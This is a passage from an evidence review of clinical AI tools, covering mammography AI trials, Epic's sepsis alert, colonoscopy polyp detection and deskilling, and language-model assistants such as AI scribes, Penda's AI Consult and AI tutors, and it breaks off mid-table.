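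Radiologists' freedom to choose which software to use distorted the comparison. Vara's "normal" tags appeared in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore contained more easy cases. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis to adjust for the tag and for which radiologists read the mammogram. The new analysis also gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

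| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Of these, invasive | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Of these, DCIS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment roughly doubled the gain in cancers detected and turned a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. It is a reasonable correction for a known bias, and the results held up in several checks, including a test of a dummy intervention that found almost no effect. But the favourable result on recalls depends on the statistical model, as it did in Lehman and colleagues' study of CAD.

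PRAIM also resembles the CAD studies in that DCIS made up much of the gain, 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, grade 1 became more common with AI and grade 3, the most aggressive, became less common. Finding more DCIS might prevent invasive cancers later, but Eisemann and colleagues accept that only two to three years of follow-up can show whether it does.

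The most striking improvement over CAD is in how often an alert leads to a cancer diagnosis. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but Vara rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw this warning on 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. That is about one warning in 11, compared with perhaps one mark in several thousand for CAD. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some.

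Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the warnings. They may have been right, or some of the women may have had a cancer that the follow-up should reveal.

The "normal" tag could make radiologists less careful. Among examinations with the tag, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, a rate almost twice as high. If the difference were real, the tag would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers in the AI group, far fewer than the safety net found. But the numbers are small and unadjusted. Radiologists may also have seen the tag and then read a mammogram outside Vara's viewer because something in the image worried them.

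### Single readers, higher recall rates and three-dimensional images

MASAI's result does not establish that AI would bring a larger gain in American clinics, where it would be added to a single radiologist. That inference assumes that one radiologist with AI can outperform two without it, but in MASAI's AI group two radiologists still read the mammograms with the highest scores. In a Norwegian study of the same software, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, 87% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10 in version 1.7. If the Swedish mammograms were similar, most women with a detectable cancer in MASAI's AI group had two readers as well as the software.

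AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single reading, provides more direct evidence. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* cites it among the new prospective studies. Among 24,543 women, breast radiologists found 140 cancers with AI and 123 without it, a 14% increase, and recalls did not change significantly. Both counts come from the same mammograms, so the study has the same second-look problem as Freer and Ulissey's early study of CAD.

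Different recall rates also make it hard to apply MASAI's result to American clinics. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, while American radiologists recall about 10%. The upper end of MASAI's uncertainty range is an 11% rise in false alarms, which in the trial would mean fewer than two more per 1,000 women. The same relative rise in an American clinic would mean about ten more per 1,000, close to what Fenton's team found for CAD in 2011. Relative changes may not carry over in this way, but if they do, a result that looks harmless in Sweden could be compatible with sizeable harm elsewhere.

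Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which radiologists using AI-supported double reading recalled 6.6% of women instead of 6.2% and found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.7. The result is encouraging, but the comparison group came from earlier years, and every mammogram still had two readers. Most women in MASAI attended screening every 18 months to two years, whereas many American women attend every year, which leaves fewer cancers for an aid to detect at each visit.

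Tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography common in the United States, has even less evidence from live use. MASAI used ordinary two-dimensional images from one manufacturer's machines. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which software had an AUC of 0.93. If the software read every examination first and only the high-risk ones went to a radiologist, human reading could fall by about 70%, but the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study used stored examinations, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew the scores.

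### American clinics and the PRISM trial

The FDA has cleared Transpara and similar products, often based on reader studies. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, an American guide for patients and doctors, states that AI improves detection by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The ends of that range match the results of PRAIM and MASAI. Both studies compared AI with double reading, but an American reader could easily take these figures as a forecast for a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

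Medicare no longer pays clinics an additional fee for running detection software. According to DenseBreast-info, insurers do not pay separately for software that measures breast density. Some providers charge women directly, as the Californian company with the $75 CAD analysis did in 2000. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has offered an AI-supported reading for about $40.

Such charges also make the software's effect harder to measure. At a radiology conference in December 2024, researchers from RadNet's AI business presented results from about 750,000 women, 36% of whom had paid for the service. The cancer detection rate was 43% higher among those who paid. The researchers attributed only about half of that difference to AI, because women at higher risk were more likely to pay. Any such estimate depends on how well the records capture each woman's risk.

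PRISM, an American trial announced in 2025, avoids this problem by randomly assigning screening mammograms at seven academic centres to be read by a radiologist with or without AI. It plans to include several hundred thousand mammograms. Nobody made this comparison on a large scale for CAD before Medicare began paying for it. PRISM has not yet reported results, and academic centres may have more specialised radiologists than the average clinic.

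### EDITH, the British trial

Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Britain's National Health Service will change its screening procedure only if a trial shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as current practice. The trial, EDITH, opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the planned enrolment at nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's leaders include Fiona Gilbert, who ran CADET II, and Sian Taylor-Phillips, a co-author of the critical review of 2021.

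The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three groups of equal size.

| Group | Who reads the mammogram | Closest earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two human readers | |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, then AI | ScreenTrustCAD |
| AI for triage | One human reader if the AI score is low, two if it is high | MASAI |

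People settle any disagreement about recall in all three groups, and in the triage group they also review every case with a very high score. The trial randomly assigns the procedure each clinic uses on a given day, so radiologists can't choose AI for the easy mammograms, as some did in PRAIM. It also randomly assigns each site one of several AI products. If the software can't read a woman's mammogram, she gets ordinary double reading but still counts in her assigned group, as she would in a national programme. Women can opt out of AI reading.

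EDITH's main measures are cancers found and women recalled. The researchers will count one more cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. A result like PRAIM's, in which more than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, could meet the first standard. Interval cancers will therefore matter a great deal. EDITH is well placed to measure them because each comparison will include about four times as many women as MASAI did, and British women wait three years between screens, which gives more cancers time to appear.

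That also delays the results. The trial had been due to start in April 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny*. The first results, on detection and recall, are due at the end of the main trial period, which is 2029 according to the registry. If recruitment takes three years from November 2026, the full results on interval cancers cannot come before late 2032. The trial offers little immediate help to an overstretched service, and the Royal College of Radiologists has warned that it will not meet the urgent need for more radiologists.

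### Software that changes during a trial

By 2032, manufacturers will presumably be selling newer software than the versions in EDITH, and can repeat the argument that CAD's defenders used against the registry studies. The software in PRAIM was updated ten times in under two years, and three of those updates changed the AI models.

The Norwegian comparison of Transpara's versions suggests that an update can improve some results without improving the most important ones. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7, the one used in MASAI. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share was 44.5% with version 2.1 and 45.0% with version 1.7.

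## Sepsis alerts and colonoscopy detection, 2017 to 2026

Few medical AI devices have evidence that they improve patients' health. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

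Two aids that came after CAD started with very different evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alert from the records company Epic before outside researchers published a thorough test of it. Many randomised trials supported software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, but they counted the growths found rather than the cancers prevented.

### How Epic's model scored patients

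Sepsis is an overwhelming reaction to an infection that can cause organ failure and death. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff before sepsis set in.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Epic's sepsis model worked. Epic built the model from the pooled records of three health care organisations. It used logistic regression, which weights each item in a patient's record, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout the patient's stay. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.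 Epic suggested between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.

Epic made two choices that made its sepsis model look more useful than it was. It defined sepsis by billing codes, which the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* calls imprecise and not clinically meaningful. It also counted antibiotics toward the score. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order could raise the score and trigger an alert to the same doctor.

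### Why hospitals installed it

Epic's sepsis model was free and ran inside record software that hospitals already had. International guidelines strongly recommended screening hospital patients for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a 2021 STAT News investigation, which found that Epic had paid some health systems up to $1 million to adopt its technology under an "honor roll" programme launched in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary. Members had to use some sepsis prediction model, but they could choose another company's or build their own.

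Medicare had paid clinics for each use of CAD, and Epic rewarded hospitals for turning features on. Neither payment depended on whether patients did better.

### The first outside tests

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's fact sheet.

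At Michigan's threshold, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. All but 183 of the 843 detected patients had received antibiotics on time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 alerted patients to find one whose treatment was late.

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. But the threshold was within Epic's suggested range, and the AUC does not depend on it. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases.

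Kamran's team then tested whether the model could alert doctors to sepsis they did not already suspect. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital three times, each time counting only the model's scores up to a different point in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
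| Until the criteria or the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the most relevant to a doctor, and it shows performance no better than guessing. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, and a patient who triggered an alert at that stage was no more likely than that to have it. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

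Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, which may make the model look slightly worse than it was. Patients without sepsis often stayed for days and so had more chances to reach a high score, while patients with sepsis often had only a few hours before doctors acted. But alerts in a hospital accumulate in the same way, so the comparison fairly reflects what staff would experience.

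Epic responded to critics by telling Becker's that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health after the hospital group adopted the model, and that Yale had found 7% fewer deaths. Without a comparison group, such figures could also reflect staff retraining or other changes in how a hospital treats sepsis. Or the model could have helped indirectly, by making staff pay more attention to sepsis in general. STAT reported that some hospitals saw benefits after spending at least a year refining the model.

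### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the model this way.

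The new version was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, about twice the share with the old version. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors' first relevant order.

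The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total. The accuracy figures could also be too favourable because the study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition. The researchers thought this effect was probably small because the number of sepsis cases had not changed after the switch.

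The number of alerts remains a problem. A patient's score is recalculated many times a day, and at the chosen thresholds only one in every 21 to 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual scores. The first figure counts a warning at any time during the stay in the model's favor. The second is closer to measuring what a nurse who receives an alert needs to know, which is whether the patient is in danger now. Staff can stop responding when most alerts are false. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

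By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. A 2026 meta-analysis examined Epic's models, and a spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that the analysis had mostly covered the first generation. That is a reasonable defence of the new version, but it does not help patients in hospitals that still use the original. The four-system study was not designed to measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

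### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is often cited as evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a version that alerted clinicians only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. At five hospitals over two years, clinicians entered their own assessments in the patient's record for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Nurses and intensive-care doctors had helped to design the system, which may partly explain why staff responded so often.

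In a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a sepsis alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* gives the relative reduction as 18%. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of patients died after a prompt response and 18% after a slower one.

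The gap does not show that the prompt response saved those lives. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 12% of them die, while another 100 have confusing symptoms and 22% die. Clinicians respond promptly to 80 of the obvious cases but only 50 of the confusing ones. Even if speed makes no difference, 15.8% of patients with a prompt response will die, compared with 19.1% of the others, which is the same gap of 3.3 points. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison will understate the benefit of speed.

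Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study also cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. Some of the doctors who responded promptly would have recognised sepsis anyway. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* nonetheless concludes that the alert can improve patients' outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly describes it as a cohort study.

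Sepsis alerts can be tested in randomised trials. The same review describes one at a Thai hospital, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This difference in treatment does not by itself show that patients' health changed. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened in practice after an alert was introduced.

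The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's commercial version of TREWS on 30 April 2026 through the 510(k) route, finding it substantially equivalent to an earlier product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. Sepsis ImmunoScore makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, whereas TREWS continuously monitors all adult patients.

The clinical evidence Innolitics (2026) lists for TREWS is an accuracy study of 7,732 hospital visits. TREWS flagged 79.4% of visits with sepsis (uncertainty range 74.2% to 84.6%). According to Innolitics, the acceptance criterion required the lower limit of that range to be above 80%, which this result did not meet. About one flag in nine was correct, close to the figure for Epic's first model at Michigan, although TREWS caught far more of the sepsis cases and sepsis was less common among its patients.

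In September 2026 Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved a new-technology add-on payment, which gives extra money to hospitals that use the device. The approval came four months after clearance, whereas CAD had waited almost three years. Unlike CAD in 2000, TREWS had been evaluated in a large study of mortality, but that study did not establish whether the alert had prevented any deaths.

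### Polyps marked on live video

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any suspicious polyps. Some of these are adenomas, benign growths that can become cancer. Detection software analyses the video during the procedure and marks possible polyps on the screen. The doctor can check each mark immediately, so a false one usually takes a few seconds to dismiss, whereas a false mark on a mammogram can lead to the patient being called back for more tests.

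Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. The Hospitalist reports that in the British COLO-DETECT trial, which took place in routine practice, doctors using Medtronic's GI Genius also found more adenomas per procedure.

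The detection rate is a surrogate for the number of cancers that colonoscopy prevents. The evidence for using it comes from large observational studies, in which patients of doctors with higher rates were less likely to develop bowel cancer before their next examination. But doctors with high rates may also examine the bowel more slowly and remove polyps more completely, and software can raise the rate without changing those habits.

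The rate also rises as much when software finds a three-millimetre adenoma in a patient who has no others as when it finds a large one close to becoming cancer. Most adenomas never turn into cancer, and the smallest are the least likely to. Removing more of them could prevent some cancers many years later, but it also means extra laboratory work, a small risk of bleeding and, for some patients, earlier repeat colonoscopies. Mammography has a similar problem with DCIS, although removing a tiny polyp is a much smaller burden than breast surgery.

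Guideline panels disagreed about this trade-off in 2025. A panel convened by the medical journal BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. The American Gastroenterological Association's panel, which considered largely the same trials, made no recommendation for or against it. Both panels accepted that the software found more adenomas, but they had to judge whether an uncertain reduction in cancer, which the trials had not measured directly, was worth the additional procedures.

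### Unaided detection after AI arrived

An aid might also make doctors worse at working without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of this in 2019. Budzyń's team looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

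| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become used to AI may be less motivated and attentive without it. The doctors may not have lost any skill, since such a loss would be surprising after three months in people with an average of 27.6 years' experience.

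A change in the patients could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The results with AI on partly support this explanation. If only unaided performance had suffered, doctors using AI should have found at least as many adenomas as before, but their detection rate was about three percentage points lower. That difference could also be due to chance, or to a loss of attention that the software only partly made up for.

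The fall in detection rates was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, but they had started with unusually high rates, which tend to fall on their own. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against blaming AI alone.

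Even if AI did cause the fall in detection, the effect on patients is uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If finding more small adenomas with AI does little for patients, missing some small ones may do little harm.

The study raises the possibility that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors may become less careful on days without it and so make the control group do worse than ordinary practice. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was three percentage points higher than the unaided rate in the same months, but three points lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. In the MASAI mammography trial, where the same radiologists read for both groups, reduced care without AI could have contributed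 to the late fall in the control group's cancer detection.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a later study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn from the software over time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order. To detect a lasting loss of skill, such trials would also need a group of doctors who had never used the software.

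### How the two aids compare with CAD

Epic's first model followed CAD's path most closely, while colonoscopy software differed mainly in the evidence available early on.

| | Mammography CAD | Epic Sepsis Model | Colonoscopy detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at adoption | Marks on old mammograms and estimates of how radiologists would respond | Epic's own accuracy figures | Randomised trials that counted adenomas |
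| Who drove adoption | Manufacturers, and Congress through Medicare | Epic, through its record software and incentive payments | Equipment makers, and doctors whose quality is judged by adenoma detection |
| When outcome data came | Large studies of practice from 2007, nine years after approval | Hospitals' own reports on deaths by 2021; the 2026 study of version 2 did not measure deaths | Trials have measured adenomas, not cancers |
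| What followed | Medicare ended the separate fee in 2017, after most clinics had bought CAD | Epic replaced the model in 2022, but many hospitals kept the old one | Guideline panels disagreed |

The problems with Epic's model were found three years after its release, sooner than those with CAD. Sepsis develops within hours or days, and hospitals already had the scores and diagnoses in their records. Wong and Otles's team needed less than 11 months of data from one hospital, so a hospital could have done a similar check before it let the model send alerts. Bowel cancer takes years to develop, so no hospital can check as quickly whether polyp software prevents it.

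## Language-model assistants in clinics, classrooms and software work, 2023 to 2026

A language-model assistant produces text or code in reply to requests in ordinary language. The same model can draft a doctor's notes, tutor a student or write a program. People have adopted these assistants faster than clinics bought CAD, and researchers ran randomised trials of them much sooner. The assistants usually improved an intermediate result, such as the quality of a clinician's notes or the amount of code written. The results for patients' health, students' learning and finished software are weaker or more mixed.

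### How many doctors use AI

The most widely quoted figure comes from the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, which reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. In EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026), however, the 81% from the same survey is the share of doctors who say their organisation uses AI, while 72% report at least one use of their own, up from 48% in 2024.

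| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Doctors whose organisation uses AI, as EMARKETER interprets it | Voluntary survey, January and February 2026 |
| 72% | Doctors who report at least one use themselves | The same survey |
| Nearly 40% | Doctors who use AI to summarise research and standards of care | The same survey |
| 30% to 34% | Visits in which doctors with a note-writing assistant used it | Randomised trial, November 2024 to January 2025 |

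The ASCO Post gives the survey's sample as 1,692 physicians, while TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 2,051. Doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered AI in general, so its results include tools other than language models.

Five years after its approval, CAD was used on about 27% of older women's Medicare screening mammograms. That figure counts examinations, while the AMA survey counts doctors, including any who ask a chatbot one question a month, so the two adoption rates are not strictly comparable. Still, adoption is much easier now, because ImageChecker required an expensive machine, whereas many assistants run in a web browser or inside record software that the clinic already has.

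### Note-writing assistants

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. Early reports were very favourable. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians with no comparison group, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Pilots at two other health systems relied on surveys with low response rates, which Mass General Brigham reports as 22% at its own hospitals after 84 days and 11% at Emory Healthcare.

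*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers gave one group Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another Nabla, and a control group no scribe. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% in the Nabla group, relative to the control group (uncertainty range 1.8% to 17.2%). In the DAX group it fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

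These averages include the many visits in which doctors did not use the scribe. Doctors in the Nabla group used it in 29.5% of visits, so if it made no difference to the other visits, it saved about a third of the writing time when they did use it. That is still less than half the 69.1% saving that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reported in simulated consultations.

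The Los Angeles results were more favourable on burnout, which is an outcome in its own right for doctors. Doctors with either scribe reported less exhaustion and a lower workload than the control group, although some of the differences for Nabla were not quite statistically significant. Workload scores fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, on a scale of 0 to 400.

Oddly, DAX did as well as Nabla on these measures while saving almost no time. Perhaps doctors find correcting a draft less tiring than writing one, or find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they hoped for may give more positive answers. A later study in JAMA found modest time savings and half an extra visit a week. Rebecca Mishuris, its senior author, told Mass General Brigham that the time saved was unlikely to explain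 the whole fall in burnout.

Researchers in Wisconsin tested ambient AI scribes in a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of clinicians start using a tool at different, randomly chosen times. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, clinicians using the scribes spent about 22 minutes less a day on documentation and were less exhausted. Their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low in certainty and finds that burnout might not improve in a new setting.

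Errors are harder to assess. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. But doctors can report only the errors they notice. If a doctor signs a note with the wrong dose, staff at another clinic may find the mistake months later, or nobody may ever find it.

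### AI Consult in Nairobi

The Kenyan company Penda Health runs primary care clinics where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. During the visit, its AI Consult tool automatically sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment, which the officer may ignore.

The first large evaluation covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The obvious next step was to test whether patients recovered better.

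*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

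| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio with AI Consult | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Reviewers judged the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
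| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower for officers without the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower for those with it. The adjusted estimate is better because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted difference is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is quite possible, but a large one is unlikely.

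The better ratings for diagnosis and treatment may partly reflect better notes. The reviewers judged what officers had written down, and AI Consult responds to the same text, so an officer could address its feedback by writing a fuller note without treating the patient differently. The results for specific conditions fit this explanation, because officers with the tool did no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure. But some of these groups were small, and the tool may have improved decisions about other conditions.

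Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert, and rated its output as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of the cases and partly in another 57%. The experts judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 72% of the cases. Film readers in Taylor's CAD experiment had also dismissed many correct marks.

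One of Penda's clinical officers, identified as Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had prompted the referral of an infant with a suspicious heart sound, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Such a case is unlikely to show up in the results of a trial with a 14-day follow-up. Only 31 patients in the trial's two groups died or were hospitalized. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

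They also caution that Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Clinics with lower standards might gain more.

### Medical advice for the public

Many people consult a chatbot without a clinician to check its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

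On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Bean and colleagues thus measured the gap between what software can do alone and what people achieve with it, the same gap that CAD's supporters had not expected. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, had suspected that the tidy questions in medical tests poorly reflect how people describe their own symptoms. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), small changes in wording could also change the advice dramatically.

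The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might ask more questions or give more detail. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are also much less capable than current ones. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing information, but a higher score on a medical exam would not establish that. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test for such tools.

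### AI tutors in three trials

Education researchers can measure outcomes more easily than screening researchers can, because schools already test their students. Even so, the results of three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 seem to conflict with one another.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The trial, which Google ran with the organisation Fab AI, included 1,763 students at 12 schools (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a two-year study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while control classes had their usual remedial lessons. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*,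 Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI assistant to their course websites.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. The third column converts each result into the rank of a student who would otherwise have been in the middle.

| Trial | Effect on scores or grades | New rank of a middle student | Use of the tutor |
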